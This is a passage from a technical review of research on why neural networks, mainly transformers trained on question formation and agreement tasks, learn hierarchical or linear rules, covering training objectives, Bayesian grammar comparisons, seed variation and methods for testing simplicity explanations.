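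Very shallow and very deep transformers rarely or never made the change. Weight norm grew during training at every depth, so it did not distinguish the depths that worked. This is weak evidence against an explanation based on small weights, because that explanation is about which rule needs smaller weights in a given network, and Murty and colleagues compared networks of different depths. A better guide was how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate the transformer's computation. The approximation was closest at the best depth, but the best-fitting trees also came to resemble the correct syntax in networks that failed the test.

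### Predicting the statement as well as the question

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the two transformer experiments also used different training objectives. Petty and Frank trained their networks to produce an output given a statement, while Murty and colleagues trained theirs as language models, which predict every word of the statement and the question from the words before it.

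Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives:

- **Language modeling**, with every word counting toward the loss.
- **Sequence-to-sequence**, in which one part of the network reads the statement and another writes the output.
- **Prefix language modeling**, which counts only the words of the output.
- **Classification**, in which the network only names the right auxiliary or other key word.
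- **Cloze completion**, in which it fills in blanks.

They trained models with five random seeds on each of five tasks where the objective applied. The tasks were English question formation, German question formation, tense inflection, active-to-passive conversion, and subject-verb agreement.

Only language modeling led to high hierarchical scores on all five tasks. On English question formation it averaged about 75%, with some seeds at 100%. Sequence-to-sequence training did well on tense inflection, and prefix language modeling did well on passives. Apart from these two cases, no seed trained with another objective reached 100% at the standard settings. Changing the depth, width and number of attention heads did not close the gap on English question formation. The best model trained with another objective was a 12-layer prefix language model, which averaged 60%, with three of five seeds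 at 100%. GRUs, which are recurrent networks, also generalized hierarchically when trained on language modeling but not with sequence-to-sequence training.

Long training is therefore not enough, because models with the other objectives were trained for just as many steps on question formation. Language modeling isn't enough by itself either. In Qin and colleagues' runs on the original data, every language model scored 0% after fitting the training set, and some began to follow the hierarchical rule only later.

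The objective probably matters because it changes what a network learns from the copied statements. To predict "does" in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", a language model has to identify "walrus" as the subject, rather than some noun inside the relative clause. A network trained only on its output can copy the word without identifying the subject. So although the questions are ambiguous, learning phrase structure helps a language model predict other parts of the training set. Ahuja and colleagues go further and argue that a hierarchical grammar is the simpler description of the data as a whole.

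### Both rules in one network

A network that scores 30% could have one unreliable rule or two competing ones. To find out which, Ahuja and colleagues looked for smaller networks inside a trained transformer. They froze its weights, gave each of its 48 attention heads a gate that could switch the head off, and trained the gates with a penalty on the number left open. One search rewarded right answers on 100 of the test questions. Another rewarded right answers on the training set and wrong answers on those 100 questions.

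They applied this to a transformer that scored 30% on the test questions after 15,000 steps. One subset of its heads scored 100% on those questions. Another scored 0% on them but 100% on questions like those in training, as the linear rule does. The linear subset first appeared at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full network scored 5%. Both remained at the end of training.

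There are about 280 trillion ways to switch 48 heads on or off, so a search that uses test answers might find a subset that the full network hardly relies on. The searches failed on networks with random weights, but this is a weak control because those networks have learned no grammar. For a stronger control, the researchers added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. They then tried 128 settings of the search and never found a linear subset. When they added examples that fit only the linear rule, they could not find a hierarchical subset. The searches therefore seem to detect something that the network learned from ambiguous training data.

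Transformers with a single head per layer were an exception. They averaged about 70% on the test questions, yet on average neither search succeeded. Ahuja and colleagues could not say what these networks were doing. The networks may have followed a rule outside the candidate set, or had both rules in the same heads, where switching off whole heads can't separate them.

### The role of the copied statements

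Qin and colleagues kept the questions fixed and changed the statements that the network had to copy. They distinguished center-embedded sentences, where a clause such as "who doesn't sing" comes between the subject and its verb, from right-branching sentences, where the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait".

In one experiment, six-layer language models were trained with 50 seeds on each of three training sets. The sets had the same questions but different copied statements. The first had none, the second had only right-branching ones, and the third had only center-embedded ones. None of the networks trained on the first two sets learned the hierarchical rule, while those trained on the third strongly favored it.

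This is a problem for any explanation based only on the simplicity of the two question rules. Each rule's program length, for example, is the same in all three conditions, so it can't explain why the outcome changed. A simplicity measure would have to cover everything the network learns, including how to predict and copy statements.

Tense inflection gave a similar result. Center-embedded sentences can appear in the main task without revealing the rule, as long as both nouns are singular or both are plural. With 5% center-embedded sentences, most networks scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and around chance on center-embedded ones. Once the share had risen to 50%, most seeds succeeded on both.

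Qin and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of copied statement in different proportions. Replacing just 1% of the center-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely. With 99% right-branching statements, networks consistently scored 0%. Removing the last 1% of center-embedded statements raised the score to about 25%, which is chance. These networks had not learned the linear rule either, at least not in a form they could apply to subjects with relative clauses. So a lack of evidence for the hierarchical rule isn't enough to make a network learn the linear one.

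### Stable and unstable runs

In all these runs, accuracy on sentences like those in training was steady, but accuracy on the test questions often swung widely. Qin and colleagues measured the swings by saving each network every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change in test accuracy from one save to the next. A network whose test accuracy alternated between 20% and 60% at successive saves would have an average change of 40 percentage points.

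For every mixture, the runs with steady test accuracy ended close to 0% or 100%. When 10% of the copied statements were right-branching, some steady runs ended near 0% and others near 100%. Mixed data also produced more runs that never settled. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, which limits the swings of networks near either end, but a network could still stay at 50%. None did, which suggests that networks tend to apply one rule throughout once they have settled.

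This holds only if the training sentences are varied enough. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct syntax trees among the copied center-embedded statements and varied that number:

| Distinct trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Steady, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Large swings |
| 50 or more | Steady and hierarchical |

Networks trained with one tree structure applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that structure or a similar one and guessed on the rest. With five structures, a test sentence's similarity to the training sentences no longer predicted whether the network got it right. But variety can also favor the linear rule. When 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, more varied trees in the other 1% made networks settle on it.

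### What an average hides

An average accuracy of 70% can mean that seven networks in ten follow the hierarchical rule perfectly, or that every network moves the right auxiliary 70% of the time. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 80 networks per setting, each with a different random seed, for 600,000 steps. When 90% of the copied statements were center-embedded, three-layer transformers clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer transformers reached 100%, but some ended at 0%. Some six-layer networks followed the linear rule even when all the copied statements were center-embedded.

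Such splits make small experiments unreliable. If 70% of seeds end up hierarchical, an experiment with five seeds will find two or fewer hierarchical networks about one time in six, and will find that all five are hierarchical about as often. The broad contrast that Ahuja and colleagues found between objectives is too consistent across tasks to be due to this kind of chance, but five seeds are too few to show that an average of 75% differs from one of 60%.

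The splits also mean that a simplicity measure based only on the architecture and the data can at best predict how often networks learn each rule.

### Adding a stack

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks with no component designed for grammar. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) added a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. A parser can store an unfinished main clause on a stack when a relative clause begins and retrieve it when the relative clause ends. The network learns by gradient descent when to store and remove items, without seeing syntax trees. The most successful version tracks many possible sequences of stack operations at once.

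The researchers trained these small language models, which had about 200,000 weights, with early stopping and five seeds per design. Besides checking the first word, they measured the probability that the network gives to the whole correct question.

| Transformer | Right first word | Whole hierarchical question | Whole linear question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 0.5% | 11% |
| One stack layer | 73% | 32% | 2% |
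| Two stack layers | 86% | 19% | 7% |

The standard transformer usually moved the correct auxiliary, so its first-word score alone would have put it on the hierarchical side. But it was far more likely to produce the whole question that the linear rule predicts than the whole question that the hierarchical rule predicts. When a score is well short of 0% or 100%, the rule a network seems to follow can depend on how much of its output researchers check.

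On a version of tense inflection that uses forms of "do", even the best stack transformer slightly favored the linear rule, though much less than the standard transformer did. A simpler stack lowered the first-word score on question formation to 33%. DuSell and Cotterell also note that weight decay generally weakened hierarchical generalization. Weight decay should help the hierarchical rule if that rule needs smaller weights than the linear one, so this is some evidence against explaining the hierarchical rule by small weights. However, they did not measure the weights that each rule requires.

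### Learning from natural text

Artificial grammars let researchers control the evidence for each rule, but children learn from much messier input. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained language models on 10 to 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what children hear and read, including transcribed speech, subtitles and simple stories. They then tested whether the models gave a higher probability to a correct question than to one with the wrong auxiliary in front, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

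Transformers trained on 10 million words scored 56% on question formation, even though the researchers had removed the sentences that directly show the right rule. Putting such sentences back at their natural rate of about 0.2% did not help, and at 100 million words the score was 52%. Transformers trained on the same amounts of Wikipedia text scored 59% to 61%. GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the larger of these transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79%.

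These scores don't show which rule the models follow. The models never turn a statement into a question, and they might prefer one sentence over the other only because it contains a familiar sequence of words. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the remaining sentences may contain other clues, so the training text can't be treated as truly ambiguous. Still, the results cast doubt on whether the high scores on artificial data carry over to natural text at this scale.

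Training a transformer's attention to follow syntax trees improved its scores on question formation, but did not help with every other construction tested. Children learn question formation faster than any of these models did. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children under about four and a half formed 38% of such questions correctly, and those between that age and six formed 80% correctly. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, because the children had to produce questions, while the models were tested by comparing two probabilities. But the children improved greatly with age, while the transformers' scores stayed close to chance as their training text grew tenfold.

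## Is the hierarchical rule chosen because it is simpler?

The linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", looks simpler than the hierarchical rule, "move the main clause's auxiliary", because only the hierarchical rule requires finding the main clause. A network that prefers simple rules should therefore learn the linear rule, yet many of the language models in the question formation experiments learned the hierarchical one. Chomsky also considered the linear rule simpler, which is partly why children's preference for the hierarchical rule seemed to require innate knowledge.

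Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) propose another answer in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*. A child has to learn a whole language, and phrase structure can make the grammar of the whole language shorter even if it makes the rule for questions longer. Ahuja and colleagues use the same argument to explain why transformers trained as language models generalize hierarchically.

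### One grammar for every sentence

Perfors and colleagues represent hierarchical syntax with context-free grammars, whose rules can split a phrase into smaller phrases. Such a grammar can use the same noun phrase rules for subjects, objects and nouns inside other phrases. Their main linear alternative is a regular grammar, which builds a sentence from left to right with rules that each add one word and determine which rules can come next. A verb follows the subject but not the object, so the regular grammar needs separate rules for noun phrases in the two positions. If noun phrases can contain relative clauses, it needs another set of rules for each position.

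Perfors and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice using 21,671 sentences that adults had said to a boy named Adam between the ages of two and five. They replaced every word with its category, so "the dog chased a cat" would become "determiner noun verb determiner noun". The corpus contained 2,336 distinct sequences of categories, called sentence types. The two hand-written context-free grammars needed 69 and 120 rules to cover them all, while the three regular grammars needed between 117 and 389.

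The comparison also included two extreme grammars, a flat grammar that just lists the sentence types in the data and a one-state grammar that lets any category follow any other. The flat grammar scored best on the eight most frequent types, and the one-state grammar scored best on the sets of 37 and 67 types. A context-free grammar scored best on the sets of 268 types or more. On the full set, it was more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the best hand-written regular grammar.

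Both context-free grammars also accepted "Can eagles that are alive fly?", although the corpus contained no question of that form. They rejected "Are eagles that alive can fly?", which the linear rule would produce. A grammar that accepts the second question needs extra rules for the fragment "eagles that alive", and no sentence in the corpus uses them. The regular grammars accepted neither question.

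### Prior and likelihood

For a grammar G and a set of sentence types D, Bayes' rule says that

P(G given D) is proportional to P(G) × P(D given G).

The prior P(G) measures a grammar's simplicity. It treats the grammar as the result of random choices about how many phrase symbols it has, how many rules each symbol gets, what each rule produces and how often each rule is used. The prior is the product of the probabilities of these choices, so a grammar that takes more choices to specify has a lower prior. Ahuja and colleagues followed Perfors and colleagues in giving a grammar with m phrase symbols a factor of (1/2)^m. Their larger context-free grammar has 25 phrase symbols, which gives a factor of one in 34 million, while the matching regular grammar has 41, which gives one in 2.2 trillion.

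The likelihood P(D given G) measures how well a grammar fits the data. It is the product of the probabilities the grammar gives to each sentence type in the data. A grammar that can also generate many other types has less probability to give to these. The flat grammar generates only the types in the data, so with 120 types it gives each a probability of 1/120. Its log-likelihood is 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574, the highest any grammar can reach on that set.

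A grammar's log-posterior is the sum of its log-prior and log-likelihood, plus a constant that is the same for every grammar. The grammar with the highest log-posterior also has the shortest two-part code.

### 120 sentence types and 12

Ahuja and colleagues made this comparison for a task called simple agreement, in which a language model must complete a phrase such as "my zebra by the yaks" with "swims" or "swim". They wrote a context-free grammar in which the verb agrees with its subject and a regular grammar in which it agrees with the most recent noun. Each grammar generated 180 sentence types, but 120 of these were common to both and therefore ambiguous. They filled in words to make 50,000 training sentences from these 120 types, and used the remaining types for testing.

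They also wrote a smaller pair of grammars without relative clauses. Each generated 18 types, 12 of them common to both. The researchers again made 50,000 training sentences. The table gives the natural logarithms for all four kinds of grammar, and values closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Prior, 12 types | Fit, 12 types | Total, 12 types |
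|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 types, the context-free grammar has the best combined score for simplicity and fit, even though the regular grammar fits slightly better. Each rule lowers the log-prior of either grammar by about 10 units, and the context-free grammar has 38 rules while the regular grammar has 63. With 12 types, the context-free grammar needs 21 rules and the regular grammar 22, so phrase structure reduces the number of rules very little. The one-state grammar then has the best combined score because it is so simple.

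The transformers' behavior changed too. On test sentences where the two rules differ, those trained on 120 types chose the verb form that agrees with the subject almost 100% of the time. Those trained on 12 types did so about 50% of the time, which indicates no preference for either rule.

A network could score near 100% on the main verb without using phrase structure. The first noun in these sentences is always the subject of the main verb, so the network could just make every verb agree with the first noun. Ahuja and colleagues checked this by counting a sentence as correct only if every verb had the right form, including verbs inside relative clauses. The first-noun rule scores 33% on this test, and the transformers did substantially better. They suspect that the same shortcut explains why sequence-to-sequence networks did well on tense inflection. In those networks, a simple classifier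 could recover a word's category only 50% of the time, compared with 99% in the language model.

The prior's factor of 1/2 for each additional symbol or rule is a choice, so they also tried 49 combinations of stricter and looser penalties. In every case, the context-free grammar beat the regular one on 120 types and lost to the one-state grammar on 12 types. So the result doesn't depend on the exact penalty, though they didn't vary the four candidates or the method of counting the data.

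### The one-state grammar

Under Ahuja and colleagues' method, the ideal learner picks whichever of the context-free and regular grammars has the higher posterior, and the transformer should follow that grammar's rule. For 12 types, the context-free grammar is about 24 million times as probable as the regular one (log posteriors of −203 and −220). The transformer showed no preference, so by this method the prediction failed.

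The account matches the result only if the one-state grammar is also a candidate. Ahuja and colleagues took this grammar from Perfors and colleagues, who had already found that it wins on small sets of sentences, so they did not invent it for this purpose. But the method doesn't specify what a transformer should do when it wins, and Ahuja and colleagues interpreted a win as predicting no preference.

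That interpretation is reasonable for the test sentences. A one-state grammar chooses each category independently, so it would get the verb right about half the time if singular and plural verbs were equally common. But it would do no better on the training sentences, and it would put the words in random order. On average, it gives each of the 12 training types a probability of about one in 24,000, while the flat grammar gives each type one in 12. A language model trained on 12 sentence patterns for 200,000 steps has almost certainly learned them far better than a one-state grammar could. A model that had memorized the patterns, as the flat grammar does, might also have no preference on new types, but the flat grammar has the worst total of the four.

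The one-state grammar also stops scoring best when the other grammars are made more compact. Ahuja and colleagues ran a search that merged phrase symbols whenever this raised the posterior. With 12 types, the merged context-free grammar scored −155 and the merged regular grammar −159, both better than the one-state grammar's −172. However, the merged context-free grammar no longer followed the hierarchical rule strictly, since it also generated sentence types that fit only the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that with so few types, the hierarchical rule doesn't justify its added complexity. The merged grammar explains the 50% score more convincingly than the one-state grammar does, because it still fits the training types fairly well. However, they did not report how much probability it gives each verb form, so we can't tell whether it really predicts 50%.

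With 120 types, merging reduced the context-free grammar's lead over the regular one from 229 to 67. Much of the original lead therefore arose because the regular grammar was written inefficiently.

The posterior also does not account for the effect of depth, since it depends only on the data and the grammars and is the same for every depth. On 12 types, transformers with two layers followed the linear rule, with main-verb accuracy near 0%, while those with more than four layers showed no preference.

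### Phrase structure and agreement

The two main grammars differ in two ways. One uses phrases and makes the verb agree with its subject, while the other works from left to right and makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. A lower total for the second grammar could come from either difference.

A context-free grammar can follow the linear rule too. In "my zebra by the yaks", a hierarchical grammar labels the whole noun phrase singular because "zebra" is singular. Another context-free grammar could label it plural because the last noun, "yaks", is plural, and then require a plural verb. It could use the same noun phrases in every position, so it would probably need about as many rules as the hierarchical grammar. A regular grammar could also follow the hierarchical rule here, because regular grammars can generate any finite list of sentence types.

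Ahuja and colleagues did not include either of these grammars among their candidates. Their comparison gives a good reason to use phrases when sentences are varied, but it doesn't establish that agreement with the subject is simpler than agreement with the nearest noun. Writing the missing context-free grammar and calculating its posterior could settle this.

The argument is stronger for questions, because the linear rule produces fragments like "eagles that alive". These aren't phrases in any other sentence, so a context-free grammar needs extra rules for them. But Ahuja and colleagues didn't do such a calculation for question formation, because their version of the task pairs each statement with a question. They say this would probably require a more complex kind of grammar that generates both sentences together. Perfors and colleagues avoided this problem by treating questions as separate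 sentences.

### Counting types or sentences

The totals in the table count every sentence type once, but the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 for each of the 120 types. Counting each type n times leaves the prior unchanged and multiplies the log-likelihood by n, so the context-free grammar's total becomes −367 − 639n and the regular grammar's −619 − 616n. The regular grammar overtakes at

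n = (619 − 367)/(639 − 616) ≈ 11.

The flat grammar overtakes the context-free one at about n = 65 and the regular one at about n = 94. The totals for several values of n are as follows:

| Copies of each type | Context-free | Regular | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,006 | −1,235 | −5,141 |
| 20 | −13,147 | −12,939 | −16,047 |
| 100 | −64,267 | −62,219 | −61,967 |
| 417 | −266,830 | −257,491 | −243,925 |

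An ideal learner that counted every training sentence would therefore memorize the 120 types. It would not favor either rule on new types, whereas the real transformers followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. Using the merged grammars hardly changes this. The merged context-free grammar stays ahead of the merged regular one at every n, but the original regular grammar overtakes it at about n = 12.

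Perfors and colleagues found the same reversal in their data. When they counted all 21,671 sentences, an average of about nine per type, the best regular grammar scored higher (−135,704) than the best context-free grammar (−145,729). Counting repeats gives fit more weight without adding new sentence types, and the context-free grammars fit worse because they generate more types that never occur.

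Perfors and colleagues count sentence types because people may store common sentences such as "How's it going?" and repeat them whole. Repetitions would then reflect how often people use a sentence but add no evidence about the grammar that first produced it. They built this idea into a model in which each sentence comes either from the grammar or from a store of earlier sentences, and the learner has to work out which. In this model, the best context-free grammar scored higher (−133,659) than the best regular one (−133,958). They could search only part of the enormous number of ways to divide the sentences between the two sources, so they regard the result as suggestive.

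This reason doesn't apply well to the transformer experiment. Ahuja and colleagues generated their training sentences by repeatedly drawing types and filling in new words, so the repetitions didn't come from a store of old sentences. The training loss also counts every sentence. They used types to focus on abstract syntax instead of word frequencies and to keep the number of sentences manageable.

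The account could assume that networks learn less from later examples than from earlier ones, but it would match the results for both 120 and 12 types only if repetitions counted for almost nothing. Wurgaft and colleagues allowed for reduced learning from later examples in their work on in-context learning by raising the number of training steps to a power below one. Here, with 120 types, the context-free grammar keeps its lead if the 417 copies of each type count as fewer than 11, which requires a power below 0.4. With 12 types, there are about 4,167 copies of each, and the one-state grammar beats the other hand-written grammars only if those copies count as fewer than 1.4, which requires a power below 0.04.

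Evidence from question formation suggests that how often each syntax tree appears in training matters, not just whether it appears. Qin and colleagues moved networks from one rule to the other by changing the mixture of copied statements, while drawing on the same stock of syntax trees for every mixture. If only the presence of each tree mattered, the proportions should have had little effect, except perhaps where one kind of statement was so rare that some of its trees dropped out.

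### What an ideal learner leaves out

The whole-grammar argument fits the broad advantage of language modeling over other objectives. A classifier that only predicts which auxiliary goes at the front of a question doesn't need a grammar of whole sentences, so the linear rule may well be simpler for that task. One exception is prefix language modeling, which did about as well as language modeling on German question formation at some settings. Nobody has calculated a separate posterior for each objective, so the argument doesn't predict how large the differences should be.

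Simplicity explains the variation across random seeds less well. On 120 types, the context-free grammar is about 10⁹⁹ times as probable as the regular one. With odds that extreme, an ideal learner would choose the same rule every time. Transformers did so on simple agreement, but on question formation the outcome varied with the seed. The odds may be much closer for question formation than for simple agreement, but checking this would require calculating them.

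Qin and colleagues object that the Bayesian account explains neither this inconsistency nor the delay before networks adopt the hierarchical rule. Counting every copy of a sentence makes the delay harder to explain. As the number of copies grows, the best grammar changes from context-free to regular to flat, whereas networks that change rules during training usually move from the linear rule to the hierarchical one.

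Ahuja and colleagues limit their claim to the first of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which are what the best solution to a problem is, what algorithm finds it, and how a physical system carries out that algorithm. They say that their results "only provide a correlation" between the grammar with the best score and the transformers' behavior, and they don't claim that the transformers contain the grammar. The correlation rests on two training sets, and one of them fits only if the one-state or merged grammar is included.

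Perfors and colleagues similarly assume that children can search effectively through all possible grammars. But gradient descent might never reach the grammar with the best score, or might reach it only from some starting weights. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) finds that trained transformers choose the simplest sufficient hypothesis for the examples in their input, but it also does not explain how gradient descent gives them this ability.

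The analysis does well on one of the earlier criteria for a fair test, because nobody designed the measure to explain these transformers. Perfors and colleagues had published the prior and all four kinds of grammar years before anyone trained them. The analysis's weaker points are the hand-written grammars, the missing candidates and the decision to count types.

### Complex data

Qin and colleagues emphasize the training data instead, especially center-embedded sentences and the variety of syntax trees. Their account could be a rival to the simplicity explanation or a more detailed version of it.

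The two explanations largely agree about center embedding. In a right-branching sentence, a verb's subject is usually close by, so a network can predict the verb from the words just before it. This is much harder when a relative clause of variable length separates the subject from its verb. Qin and colleagues say that a tree structure is then "more efficient" than a linear one, which is a simplicity argument. They also say their results show that the data determine which rule a network's simplicity bias favors. On this view, center-embedded sentences lead to the hierarchical rule because they make a linear description of the data longer.

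The explanations differ on the role of variety in the training data. Qin and colleagues interpret the failure of networks trained on very few distinct syntax trees to learn a general rule as memorization. Memorization could explain the 50% score on 12 sentence types without a one-state grammar, although sentence types and syntax trees aren't quite the same unit. But memorization ranks last in the Bayesian comparison on 12 types, even though it is simplest when there is little to memorize.

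Ahuja and colleagues' two training sets can't separate these explanations, because the larger one has ten times as many types and also contains relative clauses, which the smaller one lacks. Training on 12 types that include center-embedded sentences, and on 120 types that don't, would show which difference matters. Before training, researchers could calculate the posterior for each set, with the context-free grammar for the linear rule among the candidates. If center embedding matters mainly because it makes linear grammars longer, the networks should learn the hierarchical rule on the sets where the posterior favors that rule, whether or not those sets contain center-embedded sentences.

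## How to test a simplicity explanation of a learned algorithm

The four questions for judging a past experiment can also guide the design of a new one. Researchers should make every choice that calls for judgment before they train the networks whose algorithm they want to predict. The steps, in order, are:

1. List the candidate algorithms, including memorization, shortcuts and mixtures of two candidates. Add a category for networks that follow none of them.
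2. Fix the simplicity measure and compute it for every candidate. The calculation can use other trained networks, as when Marty and colleagues trained networks on one feature at a time, but not the networks whose choice it predicts.
3. Choose a task on which two measures disagree, as norm and rank do for the matrix with a missing entry.
4. State odds for each candidate and register them, which means publishing a dated copy together with the rules for analyzing the results.
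5. Train many seeds and count all of them, including those that never settle.
6. Identify each network's algorithm from its answers on out-of-distribution tests. Then change the network's internal parts and check that its answers change as that algorithm implies.
7. Score the prediction against a rival that also stated odds.

The internal checks in step 6 are essential when candidates give the same answers on every input, as clock and pizza do.

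### What fifty seeds can show

Suppose that 35 of 50 networks learn the simpler of two rules. For an observed share p among n seeds, a standard 95% confidence interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.7 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 56% to 81%. The claim that training always finds the simplest rule is false, since a single exception is enough to refute it. The interval also excludes the 50% expected if training favors neither rule. The result is consistent with 2 to 1 odds for the simpler rule, because the expected 67% lies inside the interval.

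Five seeds would give a much less precise estimate of how often networks learn the simpler rule. If four of the five networks learn it, the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 96%, which is compatible with no preference and with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the simpler rule. Even if 50 out of 50 networks learn it, the interval extends down to 93%.

To compare predictions, we can charge each one −log₂ of the probability it gave to each seed's result. The prediction with the lowest total is the best. For 35 of 50, the totals are as follows:

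| Stated probability of the simpler rule | Total (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0 |
| 67% | 44.2 |
| 90% | 55.1 |
| 99% | 100.2 |
| 100% | infinite |

The 2 to 1 claim scores 5.8 bits better than the coin toss, a likelihood ratio of about 54 to 1. The 90% claim had the right favorite but scores worse than the coin toss because 90% was too high.

Not all of these bits are evidence for simplicity. Someone who guessed 70% for no reason would score 44.1 bits, slightly better than the 2 to 1 claim. A simplicity explanation gains support only if the same measure gives good odds on other tasks or settings.

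### Changing the bias

A simplicity explanation can correctly predict which rule a network learns even if simplicity isn't the cause, because the simplest rule may also be the quickest to learn or the one that typical starting weights favor. The strongest test is to change the bias itself, which changes how the candidate rules rank in simplicity while the data and the candidates stay the same. If simplicity determines the outcome, the networks should switch to whichever rule ranks simplest under the new bias.

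Any such change will also affect training in other ways, so a good experiment includes a control that disturbs training about as much but leaves the ranking alone. Researchers also have to check what changed. Equalizing credit, for example, enlarged the circuit for modular addition without replacing the algorithm.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) made the most direct change so far in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, where they penalized recurrent networks for the number of bits needed to state their units, connections and weights. Each weight was written as a fraction, so 1/10 took fewer bits than 1,117/50,000. They compared this penalty with penalties on the absolute or squared weights, and with no penalty beyond a cap on the network's size. The six tasks were to predict the next symbol in strings from artificial languages. The search for better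 networks always included one that already solved the task.

On strings with two kinds of nested brackets, the description-length penalty reduced the network from 579 bits to 327, with a test loss 2% above the best possible. With the penalty on squared weights, the search produced a 2,248-bit network with a loss 21% above the best possible. The differences were much smaller on easier tasks. When only the weights could change, all four methods stayed within 0.2% of the best possible loss on two counting tasks.

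Gradient descent can't minimize this description length, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the better ones. Their experiment shows what a preference for short descriptions would do, but not whether ordinary training has one. When they trained three of the correct networks by gradient descent, the description of the weights grew from a few hundred bits to between about 4,900 and 20,500. Much of this increase probably comes from the code, which writes weights as fractions, so it may not be strong evidence against such a preference. Moving a weight from 1/2 to 0.5003 barely affects the network but makes the fraction much longer.

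They judged the networks by comparing their output probabilities with the true ones, which is stricter than checking accuracy but still tests only behavior. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had gone further in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtaining networks small enough that they could prove the answers correct for every possible input. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, checked whether the correct solution for one simple language was an optimum of different training objectives. It was an optimum for description length, but not for the usual weight penalties. Researchers can do this kind of calculation before training to find out whether training would stay at a candidate solution if it got there.

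### Learned activation functions

Gradient descent does work if we instead replace the activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, started from evidence that ReLU is a major source of the preference for simple functions. They replaced it with a curve of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve performance on held-out data. They then trained new networks with the finished curve.

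The complexity measure was total variation, which adds up the rises and falls in a network's output along a straight path between two training inputs. The new curves led to more complex functions and better accuracy on tasks such as predicting a number from an image. They hardly helped on ordinary image classification.

One experiment used an ambiguous training set in which each picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either part was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with an activation function optimized for the photographs used them much more, but relied mainly on the digits again after long enough training.

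The activation function can change which feature a network uses. But the researchers chose the activation function by how well networks did on pictures in which only the photograph was informative, so they selected for the result they wanted. To test simplicity, researchers would choose activation functions only by their effect on total variation, predict which feature networks will use with each one, and only then train networks on the ambiguous pictures.

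The new curves also made networks learn addition modulo 27 about ten times faster, nearly eliminating grokking. The learned curve looked like a sine wave. A sine neuron whose weights grow in proportion to a and b can compute a wave in a + b directly, without the products that a ReLU network has to approximate. The networks may therefore have used the Fourier algorithm with a much easier circuit, or they may have used a different algorithm. Teney and colleagues measured accuracy and learning speed in this experiment but didn't examine the circuits, and accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities.

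In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to transformers. They replaced the activation function and the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, with learned curves. They then froze the curves and retrained the transformers from scratch with six seeds. On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the new transformers learned two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. On some tasks where ordinary transformers varied widely between seeds, the variation nearly disappeared. Curves optimized for one algorithmic task rarely helped on another, and many made performance worse.

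Accuracy, speed, variation between seeds and success on longer inputs are again measures of performance. The drop in variation is still worth following up, because networks trained from different seeds can learn different algorithms. Repeating the parentheses experiment with such curves would show whether they make all the networks learn the same rule.

### Forcing a different solution

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the algorithms that networks learn on three tasks. In one task, a network receives occasional upward or downward pulses on three channels and must keep reporting the direction of the latest pulse on each. Ordinary networks solve this with eight stable states of activity, one for each combination of directions. Forty such networks, with different seeds and scales of starting weights,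 were so similar that a linear formula could convert one network's activity into another's.

The researchers then trained a new network, penalizing it according to how well its activity could reproduce that of an ordinary network. The new network still solved the task, though a little less accurately, and its activity oscillated rather than having stable states for the eight outputs. A third network, penalized for resembling either of the first two, learned another arrangement.

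To check that these were different algorithms, Qian and Pehlevan found the states where activity stops or nearly stops changing, calculated whether nearby activity returns to them, and tested how easily they could read task information from the activity. They also tested the networks under unusual conditions, and the third network did moderately better than the ordinary ones on the pulse task when noise was high. They did not alter activity inside a trained network to see how its answers changed.

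The result shows that other solutions exist and that gradient descent can reach them. It doesn't show that ordinary networks learn stable states because those states are simple, since the penalty discourages resemblance rather than simplicity. Now that both solutions are known, someone could compute a simplicity measure for each. The method would also be a good way to find missing candidates for other tasks.

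### A full design with grammars

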